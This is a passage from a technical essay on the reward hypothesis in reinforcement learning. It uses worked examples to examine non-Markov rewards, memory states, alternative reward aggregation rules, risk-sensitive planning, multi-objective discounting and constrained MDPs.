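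The result also depends on whether the value of a plan includes value from the past. If it does, two histories with reward totals of 3 and 7 can't be merged even when their futures are identical, so even an ordinary undiscounted sum requires a running total. If it includes only future value, as in Haskell's example of discounted expected utility, an ordinary sum requires no memory. Rewards equal to the change in value at each step also remove the need for a running total, because earlier rewards already account for the past. To find the smallest memory for such rewards, we can merge two histories whenever every continuation would add the same amount to both.

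Habit formation shows how much merging can save. Suppose people get used to a level of consumption and enjoy only what exceeds it. One of Haskell's models summarises the past in a habit stock z. After a year with consumption c, the new stock is

z′ = αz + (1 − α)c,

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how slowly habits change. The year's utility depends on c − z. In the simplest case it equals c − z, so the reward depends on past consumption only through z.

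Suppose α is 0.5 and the person starts with a habit of 4. Consuming 4 and then 8 yields utilities of 0 and 4, for a total of 4. Consuming 8 and then 4 yields 4 in the first year but raises the habit to 6, so the second year yields −2 and the total is 2. The person prefers the rising stream, and a sum can represent this preference if the state includes the habit stock.

Many histories lead to the same stock. Consuming 8 and then 6 leaves it at 6, as does consuming 4 and then 8. After either history, consuming 7 yields a utility of 1 and raises the stock to 6.5, so the person doesn't need to remember which occurred. Two different stocks can't be merged, because a higher stock makes every plan worse.

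Although the habit stock is a single number, it can take infinitely many values, so a learner that stores its estimates in a table would have to round it. The state may also need information that doesn't affect preferences. If two histories lead to the same habits but different bank balances, the person has to know the balance to work out what they can afford.

Haskell's theory doesn't guarantee that many histories can share a memory state. If each of the 10²⁰ histories adds a different arbitrary amount to its continuations, no two can share one. The theory covers only finite horizons, and it may combine the present and the future by some operation other than addition. To get a sum, we also need the telescoping rewards and a goal that averages the values of trajectories.

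*Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) also addresses rewards that depend on more than the current state. According to Bowling and colleagues, it shows that a simple procedure for constructing a state resolves the two-room problem. Remembering the last action is enough for that task. If the robot earns 1 each time it does the opposite of its last action, and the discount factor is 0.9, both acceptable policies have a return of 9, while always mopping and always polishing have a return of 0.

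Constructing a state shows that some amount of memory is enough, and Haskell's conditions can then show whether all of it is needed. Here the state must record the last action, because mopping is good after polishing but bad after mopping. If a single repetition ruins the whole run, the state must also record whether any repetition has occurred.

### Goals that memory does not fix

The telescoping construction needs a value for every finite history. For goals about endless runs, it therefore matters whether a finite part of the run can determine if the goal is met.

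A robot fails the goal "never leave the room" as soon as it leaves. As we saw, no discounted Markov reward ranks policies correctly for this goal, but an undiscounted reward can if the state records whether the robot has ever left. With a reward of −1 for the first departure, the expected total is minus the probability of ever leaving. A robot that always stays gets 0, and every robot with a constant positive chance of leaving at each step gets −1 in the long run.

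We have to compare these long-run totals directly. At every cutoff Bowling and colleagues use, a robot with a 0.1% chance of leaving per step is ahead of one with a 0.2% chance, although the logical formula treats the two as equally bad.

Suppose a robot can charge its battery at any step, and its goal is to return to the charger infinitely many times. No finite history determines whether the robot succeeds, because it could later stop charging for good or start again.

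Even remembering the whole history does not help when success means charging infinitely often. Suppose some history-dependent rewards gave running totals that approached 1 on every successful run and 0 on every failed one. If the robot charges at every step, its total must eventually rise above 0.9, because charging forever is a success. If it then stops charging, the total must eventually fall below 0.1, because never charging again is a failure. A robot that stops charging whenever its total rises above 0.9 and resumes whenever it falls below 0.1 therefore charges infinitely often and succeeds, but its total keeps falling below 0.1 instead of approaching 1, so no such rewards exist.

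Rewarding each charge and using the long-run average doesn't represent the goal either. Suppose each charge earns a reward of 1, and one policy charges at every hundredth step. Another policy has a 50% chance of charging at every step forever and a 50% chance of getting stuck and never charging again. The second policy has the higher expected average, 0.5 compared with 0.01, but fails half the time.

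Adding memory also can't make summed rewards represent a goal that depends on the whole distribution of trajectories other than through an average. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. Its score is its average total minus a penalty for variance, say three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so the variance is zero and the score is 1. The agent has to remember the first reward to do this, and Bowling and colleagues say that adding that reward to the state overcomes the problem.

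Adding memory does make the best policy expressible, since the designer can reward choosing the opposite. But the goal is still not an average of trajectory values. A guaranteed total of 0 scores 0 and a guaranteed total of 2 scores 2, but an even chance of either scores 1 − 3 = −2. Under any reward, however much history it depends on, the value of the coin toss would be halfway between the values of the two guaranteed totals. This goal violates the independence axiom, so the telescoping construction doesn't apply to it.

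### Does the reward hypothesis still claim anything?

Telescoping can turn any assignment of values to histories into a sum of rewards, so it seems to protect the reward hypothesis from counterexamples. Suppose a critic describes a goal that depends on structure, such as finishing in the craft one started with. A defender can assign a value to every history and use the differences between successive values as rewards. But this works for any values, so we learn nothing from it about the critic's goal. The defender has to value whole histories first and then derive the rewards from those values.

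This objection is right that if rewards may depend on the whole history, the words "cumulative sum" in Sutton's sentence don't rule out any way of valuing finite histories. But the rest of the sentence still requires a goal to rank all gambles, and to rank them by the average of a single number. A judge who can't compare justice with mercy fails the first requirement, and the goal that penalises variance fails the second.

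Bowling and colleagues require each reward to depend only on the latest experience, which keeps the claim that a trajectory's value is a sum from being trivial. They need a fifth axiom to meet this requirement. But the requirement has this effect only if we decide what counts as an experience before considering the goal. If each observation includes a full record of the past, every history-dependent reward becomes a Markov reward. The same problem arises when we redescribe a second year at A as "A after A".

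We can also limit the memory without forbidding it. The table compares three versions of the hypothesis for finite histories.

| What a reward may depend on | What a goal must satisfy | A goal this excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | The four axioms | A high average with a penalty for variance |
| A memory with a fixed number of states | The four axioms, and histories that merge into no more than that number of groups | Doing one thing any number of times and then another equally often |
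| The latest observation and action | The four axioms and temporal gamma-indifference | Staying with one craft |

The version with limited memory is probably the most useful, because it turns the hypothesis into a claim about how much of the past people's goals depend on. That amount may vary. An errand with three stages needs four memory states. If Velleman is right that later events can change the meaning of almost anything earlier in a life, valuing a life may require remembering most of it. The experiments with reward machines are weak evidence on this point, because the researchers chose tasks that small machines can describe.

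It also matters who has the memory. Bowling and colleagues consider two cases. The agent can work out the reward from its own observations, or a designer who may observe more can send it. In the second case, the designer can remember things the agent can't. On the bridge with a rebate on every tenth crossing, if the designer keeps count, the agent receives the right rewards and their sum represents the goal exactly. But an agent that doesn't know the count can't tell when one more crossing would earn the rebate, so it may turn back after the ninth.

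## What if rewards are combined by a rule other than addition?

Instead of adding memory to the state and summing different rewards, a designer can keep the original rewards and change the aggregation rule, the function that turns a sequence of rewards into one number. The climber who judges a trip by its highest camp needs the maximum, as does a chemist who cares only about the best compound found. A network engineer may care about the slowest link on a route and so need the minimum.

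The choice of rule can change which trajectory is best:

| Rewards, in order | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 5, 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 |

The sum favours the first trajectory, the mean the second and the maximum the third.

### Combining rewards one at a time

Much of the sum's appeal is that a program can compute it recursively, and many other rules share this property, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, show. Their method starts from an initial value at the end of the trajectory and works backwards, updating one or more running numbers with each reward. If necessary, a final calculation turns these numbers into the result. For the rewards 1, 1, 7, the steps are:

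| Reward | Sum | Maximum | Count and total, for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | −∞ | 0 and 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 and 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 2 and 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 and 9 |

The sum and the maximum can each be computed by keeping one running number. The mean requires two, the total and the count, because a mean of 3 could come from any number of rewards. For example, a total of 9 over 3 rewards gives a mean of 9 / 3 = 3.

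For the variance, we also need the total of the squared rewards, here 49 + 1 + 1 = 51. The variance is then 51 / 3 − 3² = 8. The count, the total and the total of squares also give the Sharpe ratio, a measure of investment performance that divides the mean return by its standard deviation, here 3 / √8, or about 1.06. Finding the fifth-largest reward requires keeping the five largest rewards so far.

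The median doesn't fit this scheme because any reward so far may turn out to be the middle one, so the list of stored rewards keeps growing. Semivariance, which counts only deviations below the mean, has a similar problem because the program can't determine which rewards are below the mean until it has processed them all.

Tang and colleagues use the same recursion to evaluate a policy. Write τ(s) for the running numbers that describe all rewards from state s onwards, and ▷ for the update. If nothing happens by chance, then

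τ(s) = r(s) ▷ τ(s′),

where s′ is the next state. When ▷ is discounted addition, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for a fixed policy.

The equation may not have a unique solution. Suppose an agent loops forever, earning 1 at every step. The maximum is 1, but every number from 1 upwards satisfies the equation τ = max(1, τ), so an algorithm that starts with a guess of 50 will stay at 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, the equation becomes τ = max(1, 0.9τ), and 1 is the only finite solution. Tang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, in a suitable sense, whenever the update shrinks the distance between any two sets of running numbers by at least a fixed proportion.

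### From evaluating to choosing

A recursion that evaluates every policy correctly may still fail to find the best one. Suppose a trajectory's value is the mean of its rewards, and a walker's first step earns 0 and leads to a fork. One path earns a single 6 and ends, and the other earns 5 three times. At the fork, the first path has the higher mean, 6 compared with 5. But when the first step is included, the means are 3 and 3.75, so the second path is better. A planner working backwards misses it because it picks the 6 at the fork and keeps that choice when it evaluates the start.

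Tang and colleagues give an equation for optimal behaviour, but it assumes that one policy is best from every state, and in this example no such policy exists. When outcomes are guaranteed, working backwards gives the right answer if putting the same reward in front of two continuations never reverses their ranking. This is the memorylessness condition discussed earlier, applied only to guaranteed outcomes. The sum, the maximum and the minimum meet it, but the mean, the variance and the Sharpe ratio do not.

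Chance makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose an agent can either toss a coin twice, earning 10 or 0 each time, or take a guaranteed 6. The tosses have a 75% chance of producing at least one 10, so their expected maximum is 7.5. But each toss is worth 5 on average, so the maximum of their expected rewards is only 5. An agent that maximises the expected maximum tosses the coin, while one that maximises the maximum of the expected rewards takes the 6. According to Tang and colleagues, a 2006 method for maximising the best reward conflates the two. They consider both goals legitimate for different purposes.

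If the goal is to maximize the expected value of the largest reward, the agent also needs to remember its best reward so far. Suppose it can take a certain reward of 5 or toss a coin for 8 or 0. If it has earned nothing yet, the certain 5 is better, because the toss gives an expected maximum of only 4. If its best reward so far is 4, the toss is better, because its maximum will be 8 if it wins and 4 if it loses, for an expected maximum of 6.

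Once the state includes the best reward so far, an ordinary sum works too. The designer can reward the agent whenever it sets a new record, by the amount it exceeds the old one. Starting from a record of 0, the rewards 1, 1, 7 become 1, 0, 6, which add up to 7. This is the same telescoping construction as before, and it requires storing only one extra number in the state.

### Landers, hoppers and portfolios

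Tang and colleagues tested their approach by changing the aggregation rule in three standard learning algorithms but not the rewards. The simplest environment was a three-by-four grid, which an agent had to cross from corner to corner. Each step carried a small penalty that varied from square to square, and reaching the goal earned a positive reward. An agent that maximised the discounted maximum ignored the penalties and took a short route, while one that maximised the discounted minimum was more cautious.

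In simulations, some rules worked badly. A lunar lander trained to maximize the sum of its rewards minus their variance stayed in the air until the mission ended, because good landings and crashes both produce extreme rewards, which increase the variance. Training the lander on its minimum reward worked better and led to a careful descent. But a one-legged robot trained on the minimum stopped moving its joints and fell over, because its lowest rewards usually came from the penalty for moving them. A four-legged robot trained on the maximum ran so fast that it rolled over.

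The rewards in these simulations came from environments designed for summing, which may explain some of the failures. A reward for forward speed, for example, works in a sum because a robot that falls over stops collecting it. Under the maximum, a robot can score well with one very fast step, even if it then falls. Changing the rule may therefore require redesigning the rewards too, although avoiding that work is part of the method's appeal. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an aggregation rule is itself a design problem.

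Their most practical experiment was in finance. Agents divided money among 11 sectors of the S&P 500 share index, using data from 2006 to 2021. Each agent trained on five years of data and was tested on the second year after that period. The researchers repeated this over ten overlapping periods with five random seeds. They compared their method with two others that turn the Sharpe ratio into step rewards. One uses an approximation of how each return affects the ratio, and the other rewards the agent with the change in the ratio from one step to the next.

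| Method | Sharpe ratio in the test years (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Recursive aggregation | 1.12 ± 0.92 |
| Differences between successive values | 0.48 ± 0.79 |
| Approximate effect of each return | 0.29 ± 1.22 |

The new method was best or close to best in eight of the ten test years. But the standard deviations are larger than the gaps between its average and those of the other two methods, so the result is encouraging rather than conclusive.

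Tang and colleagues say their method optimises the exact Sharpe ratio over the whole trajectory, but their theory doesn't guarantee this. The algorithm they used here, PPO, picks actions partly at random. In another experiment with PPO, they acknowledge that their version effectively combines expected rewards rather than averaging the combined rewards. The method also evaluates each decision by the Sharpe ratio of the returns still to come, but the best decision for the whole period can depend on the returns so far, as with the walker at the fork.

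### Variation within a trajectory and between trajectories

The variance in these experiments measures how much rewards vary within one trajectory, whereas risk usually means how much the total varies between possible trajectories. Either can be zero when the other is not. A policy that always earns 0 and then 2 has varying rewards, but its total is always 2. If a policy instead tosses a coin at the start and then earns either 1 twice or 5 twice, its rewards are constant within each trajectory, but its total can be 2 or 10.

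If a rule scores each trajectory separately, we can treat the score as that trajectory's value. Ranking policies by their average score then satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so step rewards with enough memory can represent the goal. This covers the expected maximum reward in a trajectory and the expected variance of rewards within one. It doesn't cover every criterion that depends on how total rewards are distributed across trajectories.

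Consider the mean total minus its variance. A certain 1 scores 1 and a certain 0 scores 0, so the 1 is better. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets this payment or loses 10:

| Heads | Tails | Mean | Variance | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −4.5 | 30.25 | −34.75 |
| 0 | −10 | −5 | 25 | −30 |

Mixing both options with the same loss has reversed their ranking, which violates the independence axiom. The new ranking is also hard to defend because the first gamble scores lower even though it pays more on heads and the same on tails. It scores lower because raising the better outcome moves that outcome further from the mean.

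This also affects the variance example from Bowling and colleagues, in which an agent gets 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. They say that the example violates temporal gamma-indifference. Their remedy, remembering the first reward, works for the four deterministic policies. Suppose choosing 1 after a 0 earns 2, choosing 0 after a 1 earns 1, and nothing else earns anything. The expected returns then put the policies in the correct order:

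| Policy | Mean minus three times the variance | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always choose 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Always choose 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Repeat the first reward | −2 | 0 |

But Bowling and colleagues also allow random policies. Suppose an agent always chooses 1 after a 0, and chooses 1 with probability two thirds after a 1. Its total is 2 with probability one third and 1 otherwise, so the mean is 4/3, the variance is 2/9 and the score is about 0.67. Always choosing the opposite and always choosing 1 both score higher. Yet the random policy is a mixture of those two, so its expected return under any step reward lies between theirs, no matter how much the state records.

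Memory therefore can't reproduce the whole ranking, which Bowling and colleagues' own version of the reward hypothesis requires.

### Planning with a running total

Ordinary dynamic programming stores one number for each state, the expected return from there. Distributional dynamic programming stores the probabilities of all the possible returns, but on its own this adds little for an agent concerned with risk. In 2024, Marthe and colleagues concluded that, for undiscounted tasks of limited length, it could optimise only exponential utilities, which ordinary dynamic programming can also handle. Unlike most other functions of the return, an exponential utility (e to the power of a multiple of the return) lets the agent ignore past rewards when choosing what to do next, because those rewards multiply the value of every continuation by the same number.

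Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, therefore add a running record of past rewards to the state. They call it the stock. After a reward r, the stock c becomes

c′ = (c + r) / γ.

Without discounting, the stock is its starting value plus all the rewards so far. With discounting, each step adds the reward to the stock and divides the sum by γ, which expresses the stock in the units of the next step's rewards. If the stock is −10, the reward is 2 and γ is 0.9, the new stock is about −8.89, because the agent now needs 8.89 in the next step's units to make up the remaining 8.

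The designer can set a target return of 10 by starting the stock at −10 and having the agent bring the final stock as close to 0 as possible. After undiscounted rewards of 7, the stock is −3, so the agent seeks 3 more. If it were in the same place with a stock of −8, it would seek 8 more. Abel and Ho mention this recent work for goals like that of the finance officer, who wanted yearly spending to stay close to 100.

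The algorithm works backwards much like ordinary dynamic programming. For each combination of state and stock, it combines each action's reward with the stored distribution of later returns, adds the stock, and keeps the action whose resulting distribution scores best. If the task lasts at most fifty steps, fifty rounds are enough to find an optimal policy.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that this works for tasks of limited length if the criterion meets two conditions. The first, which they call indifference to mixtures, requires that if one set of outcomes is at least as good as another from every starting point, it is still at least as good when the starting point is random. The second requires that multiplying all returns by the discount factor never reverses a ranking. If either condition is not met, the method fails in some environments even with a perfect estimate of the best returns.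 For endless tasks with discounting, their guarantee also requires that a small change in the distribution of returns changes the score at most proportionally.

| Goal | Limited length, no discount | Limited length, discounted | Endless, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest expected distance from a target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest average over the worst outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
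| Smallest expected squared distance from a target | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Highest probability of exceeding a threshold | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |

In fact, for tasks of limited length without discounting, the method can optimise the average of any function of the return.

The approach in the last row of the table fails for endless tasks because the agent can procrastinate. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and earn nothing, and its goal is a return above 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting ten steps reduces the value of the reward to about 0.35, which is still above 0. At every step, then, waiting seems just as good as collecting. If the algorithm breaks these ties in favour of waiting, the agent waits forever and gets nothing.

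Mean minus variance fails the first condition, as the earlier coin toss shows. Suppose the agent loses 10 on tails and can choose between 1 and 0 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, a certain 1 scores higher than a certain 0, so an algorithm working backwards picks the 1. Before the toss, however, the plan to take the 0 scores −30, while the plan to take the 1 scores −34.75. The stock doesn't help, because it records the rewards the agent has received, not the loss it would have suffered on tails.

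Conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes, isn't an average of trajectory values either. If returns of 0, 4, 8 and 12 are equally likely, the average of the worst half is 2. But planners can still optimise this measure by fixing a threshold in advance, minimising the expected shortfall below it, and then searching for the threshold that gives the best result. In the method of Ávila Pires and colleagues, the starting stock sets this threshold.

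A similar approach works for the variance, which is the smallest average squared distance between the return G and any fixed number b. We can fix b, give each return the value G − (G − b)², and then search for the best b. In the coin example the best b is −5. Ending with 0 is then worth 0 − 25 = −25, and ending with 1 is worth 1 − 36 = −35, so the agent sticks to its plan and takes the 0.

This explains why memory only partly fixes Bowling and colleagues' example. If b is fixed at the best policy's mean, the goal is an ordinary trajectory value, which step rewards can represent. But the variance of every other policy is measured from that policy's own mean, so no single b scores every policy correctly.

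Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a neural-network agent on these principles. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could achieve various specific scores within a range, depending on its starting stock.

### Goals about where an agent spends its time

Some goals concern how an agent divides its time between states. In maximum-entropy exploration, for example, the agent tries to spread its visits across states as evenly as possible, usually to learn about its environment before it has a task. This is the entropy of the agent's state visits, unlike the entropy bonus discussed earlier, which measures how evenly a policy chooses between actions.

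Suppose a robot can divide its time between a kitchen and a hall. The entropy of that division is 0 if the robot stays in one room and log 2, or about 0.69, if it spends equal time in each. No fixed reward for being in each room can make equal time better than both always staying in the kitchen and always staying in the hall, because its average reward is halfway between theirs. If the two rooms have the same reward, all three policies tie.

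A reward that changes during training can still lead the robot to split its time equally between the rooms. If the robot has spent 80% of its time in the kitchen and 20% in the hall, the designer can set each room's reward to minus the natural logarithm of its share of the time, which gives 0.22 for the kitchen and 1.61 for the hall. The robot then goes to the hall more often, and the designer updates the rewards, which become equal once the shares are equal.

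It also matters whether we measure entropy within each trajectory or on visits averaged over trajectories. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between two rooms and then stays in the chosen room forever spends half its time in each room on average, so its expected visits have an entropy of about 0.69. But each run covers only one room, so the entropy within each trajectory is 0. For a robot that keeps alternating between the rooms, that entropy is about 0.69. If a designer wants every run to cover both rooms, the robot should maximise the entropy within each trajectory.

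### Rules that ignore order

The sum, mean, maximum, minimum, range and variance ignore the order of rewards, so each gives 1, 1, 7 the same value as 7, 1, 1. Discounting the maximum makes timing matter, but only as it does in a discounted sum, where each reward shrinks with its position regardless of the other rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 7 counts as 7 in first place and 5.67 in third.

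Rules that ignore order can still represent some interactions that a sum cannot. In the two-craft example, give a year at A a reward of 0 and a year at B a reward of 1. The range, meaning the highest reward minus the lowest, is then 0 for staying and 1 for switching, so 10 minus six times the range gives the original values of 10 and 4. For the two-room robot, if mopping earns 0 and polishing earns 1, the two acceptable policies have a range of 1 and the other two deterministic policies have a range of 0. Both goals depend on whether the steps are alike, regardless of their order.

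With a third year, the number of switches depends on order. Someone who spends the years at A, A and B switches once, and someone who spends them at A, B and A switches twice. Both sequences contain two rewards of 0 and one of 1, so any rule that ignores order gives them the same value.

Tang and colleagues' framework allows rules that depend on order, because the update can compare each reward with the one that follows. Counting switches requires two running numbers, the next year's reward and the number of switches after that. The peak-end rule also requires two, the most intense moment and the last one. But if two trajectories have the same rewards in the same order, as Velleman's two marriages do, every aggregation rule gives them the same value. The rewards would have to change for the two to be valued differently.

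## Is a single number enough when there are several goals?

Bowling and colleagues use the example of a self-driving taxi, with goals like safety, punctuality and low running costs, to ask whether one number can capture all the trade-offs. This concern is separate from whether value adds up over time, and either concern can be justified without the other.

Suppose a family rates each day of a holiday for rest and for adventure. One week totals 50 for rest and 20 for adventure, and another totals 20 for rest and 50 for adventure. Both ratings add up over the days, but the family may have no rate for trading rest against adventure. In the two-craft example, by contrast, the trajectories are easy to rank, but no Markov rewards add up to their values.

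If the family decides that a point of adventure is worth two points of rest, one number per day is enough. Each day's reward is its rest rating plus twice its adventure rating, and the weeks total 90 and 120. This works because the exchange rate is the same every day. If the family discounts one goal faster than the other, the rate changes over time.

### Goals with different discount factors

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that can either work or play at each step. Playing earns 0.5 towards one goal, which has a discount factor of 0.5. Working earns 0.3 towards another, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent gives the goals equal weight and adds their discounted returns.

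| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent gives the goals equal weight again tomorrow, it will face the same plans with the same values and play again. It puts off work every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

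The original plan doesn't give the goals equal weight after the first step. From the agent's starting point, the weight on play halves at each step, while the weight on work falls by only a tenth:

| Step | Weight on play | Weight on work | Value of playing | Value of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

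After three steps, play's weight is about 17% of work's. An agent that keeps these weights works from the second step onwards, as it planned, but one that resets them to 1 and 1 reverses its plan.

No Markov reward can make the original plan the only best one. The example has a single state, so an agent with a Markov reward and a constant discount faces the same problem at every step. If playing is a best choice now, it will still be a best choice tomorrow.

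Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. Suppose that each goal's preferences and the combined preferences all satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, which prevents an agent from reversing its plans. Pitis adds three requirements for combining them:

- Pareto indifference: if two prospects are equally good for every separate goal, they are equally good overall.
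- Unrestricted domain: the method has to work for any separate preferences that satisfy the axioms, including preferences with different discounts.
- Sensitivity: each goal can make a difference to the combined ranking.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant, with the same weights in every state. Suppose a step can be followed by either of two continuations that are equally good for the first goal but differ in value by D for the second. If the second goal has weight w₂ and discount γ₂, the combined values differ by w₂D after the step and by w₂γ₂D before it. If the combined preferences have a discount of γ, the difference before the step must also equal γw₂D, so γ = γ₂. Swapping the goals gives γ = γ₁, so the method fails whenever the two discounts differ.

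Pitis resolves this by letting the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount. It only needs to remember the product of each goal's discounts so far, not everything it has done. In the work and play example, we can set the combined discount to 0.9. The reward for working is then always 0.3, while the reward for playing starts at 0.5 and is multiplied by five ninths at each step. A step counter would be enough memory here, but if the discounts depended on states and actions, the agent would need the accumulated products.

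Every plan in the example has a single value, and with the extra memory a single reward can represent it, so the result doesn't show that a trajectory's value needs more than one number. The impossibility also disappears if all goals ought to have the same discount. Pitis leaves open whether there is one correct discount, but points out that when a household robot serves a married couple, there is no reason to assume that both spouses are equally patient.

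With memory, the weights at the first step determine everything the agent does later, even if its preferences change, and perhaps they shouldn't. Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent mixes its inherited weights with fresh ones at each step. In one example, the agent's taste gradually shifts from constant play to occasional play. An agent that uses only fresh weights plays for five steps and then at every tenth step. An agent whose mix is 90% inherited weights plays once, works for 14 steps, and then plays at every tenth step. Judged by the preferences at the first step, the mixing agent's plan is worth 3.105, compared with 2.635 for the other agent's plan and a maximum of 3.2.

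### A minimum for a second goal

A designer who can't settle on an exchange rate between two goals may prefer to maximise the expected return for one while requiring a minimum expected return for the other. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

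Replacing the minimum with a weight doesn't work in general, as one of Szepesvári's simulations illustrates. In factory terms, a filter costs 1 per step to run and has to run at least half the time on average. The cheapest policy is to run it with probability one half at each step. If the designer instead drops the minimum and pays the factory a bonus for each step with the filter on, the factory never runs the filter when the bonus is below 1 and always runs it when the bonus is above 1. At exactly 1, all policies tie, including never running it.

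An algorithm can still find the right policy by changing the bonus during training, raising it when the filter runs too little and lowering it when it runs too much. Szepesvári found that the bonus had to adjust faster than the policy. When it adjusted more slowly, the policy kept switching between always running the filter and never running it.

In another of Szepesvári's examples, what an agent may do from one starting point depends on how likely it was to start at another. The agent starts on the left or on the right, and only its first step counts. On the right, it earns 1 towards both goals. On the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move and earn 1 towards the first goal but −1 towards the second. Its expected reward for the second goal must be at least 0. If the agent always starts on the left, it has to stay there. But if it has an even chance of starting on either side, it can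 always move when it starts on the left, because the possible gain on the right offsets the loss on the left.

The independence axiom excludes this kind of dependence. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate the conflict with an agent that chooses L or R twice. We can think of its two rewards as earnings and safety:

| History | Earnings | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
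| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise expected earnings while keeping expected safety at 0 or above. Any gamble that meets the minimum is better than any that doesn't. Let A be a coin toss between RL and RR, and compare it with a certain LL. Then mix each of them with RR in equal parts:

| Gamble | Expected earnings | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| Even chance of A or RR | 0.25 | 0.5 |
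| Even chance of LL or RR | 0.5 | 0 |

A is better than LL, because LL doesn't meet the minimum. Both mixtures meet it, and the one with LL earns more. Adding the same chance of RR to both options reverses their ranking, which violates independence.

The goal also violates continuity. Let B be a coin toss between LR and RR, with expected earnings and safety of 0. A is better than B, and B is better than LL. Continuity would require some mixture of A and LL to be exactly as good as B. But even a tiny chance of LL lowers expected safety below 0, which makes the mixture worse than B, while A with no chance of LL is better. (Bowling and colleagues use RR rather than LL as the worst option here, but RR meets the minimum in their own table, so the argument needs LL.)

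The goal violates independence, so it isn't an average of trajectory values, and adding memory can't turn it into a sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their definition of a goal. Szepesvári thinks such problems directly contradict the idea that a single reward is enough for anything we want an agent to do.

Who is right depends on whether the minimum is the designer's goal or a convenient rule for pursuing it. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between LL and RR, and the coin selects LL. Expected safety was 0 before the toss, but now safety will certainly be −1. If the designer's goal was a minimum on the average, this outcome is acceptable. A designer who would want to stop the agent at this point cares about actual safety and was using the average as a stand-in. That designer could instead penalize harm, or give a low value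 to every trajectory with negative safety, and a single number can represent either goal.

Sometimes an average describes something that really happens. In a fleet of 10,000 taxis, good safety records in some cars can offset bad ones in others. The trajectory to evaluate is then the record of the whole fleet, and its value can depend on total safety. Similarly, if a permit requires the factory to run its filter on 50 days out of 100, the state can include a count of the days the filter has run.

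A minimum on an expected value does seem to be the goal itself when someone cares about risk as such. A regulator might forbid a company to expose its neighbours to more than a certain risk, whether or not anyone is harmed. Such a rule is reasonable, and the value of what actually happens doesn't capture it. But many constraints are probably popular because it is easier to name an acceptable level of safety than to say how much money a unit of safety is worth.

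### When neither trajectory is better

A constraint still determines which policy an agent should choose, but the family comparing two holidays may have no ranking at all. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. They suggest that happiness and justice may be similarly incomparable, and that a walk on the beach and breakfast may have no common measure.

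The walk and the breakfast are a weak counterexample to using a single reward number. People can choose between them without already having a common unit, and we can derive one from such choices if they satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The completeness axiom fails only if someone still has no ranking of the options after considering them.

Incomparable options can be hard to tell apart from equally good ones, but slightly improving one of them helps. Suppose one taxi trip takes 30 minutes and has a safety score of 6, while another takes 40 minutes and has a score of 9. A passenger thinks neither is better. If the trips were equally good, shortening the first to 29 minutes would make it the better one. If the passenger still thinks neither is better, the trips are incomparable. A single number can't represent this, because it would have to give the 40-minute trip the same value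 as both the 29-minute and the 30-minute trip, although the 29-minute trip is better than the 30-minute one.

Two numbers can represent a preference that leaves some trips unranked, if one trip counts as better only when it is at least as good in both respects and better in at least one. In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a theory of preferences without the completeness axiom, which requires people to be able to compare any two options. *Three Dogmas* notes that he criticised the axiom for demanding too much of people.

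An agent still has to act. If it treats incomparable trips as interchangeable, it could exchange the 29-minute trip for the 40-minute one, and then that one for the 30-minute trip, ending up with a slower trip that is no safer than the first. This is an argument for completeness, but not a decisive one, because an agent that remembers which trips it has turned down can refuse any that are worse than one of them.

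A single reward may also be good enough in practice if the passenger will accept any trip that isn't worse than another in every respect. Any positive weights on speed and safety will select such a trip, but they also add a preference between the two trips that the passenger never had.

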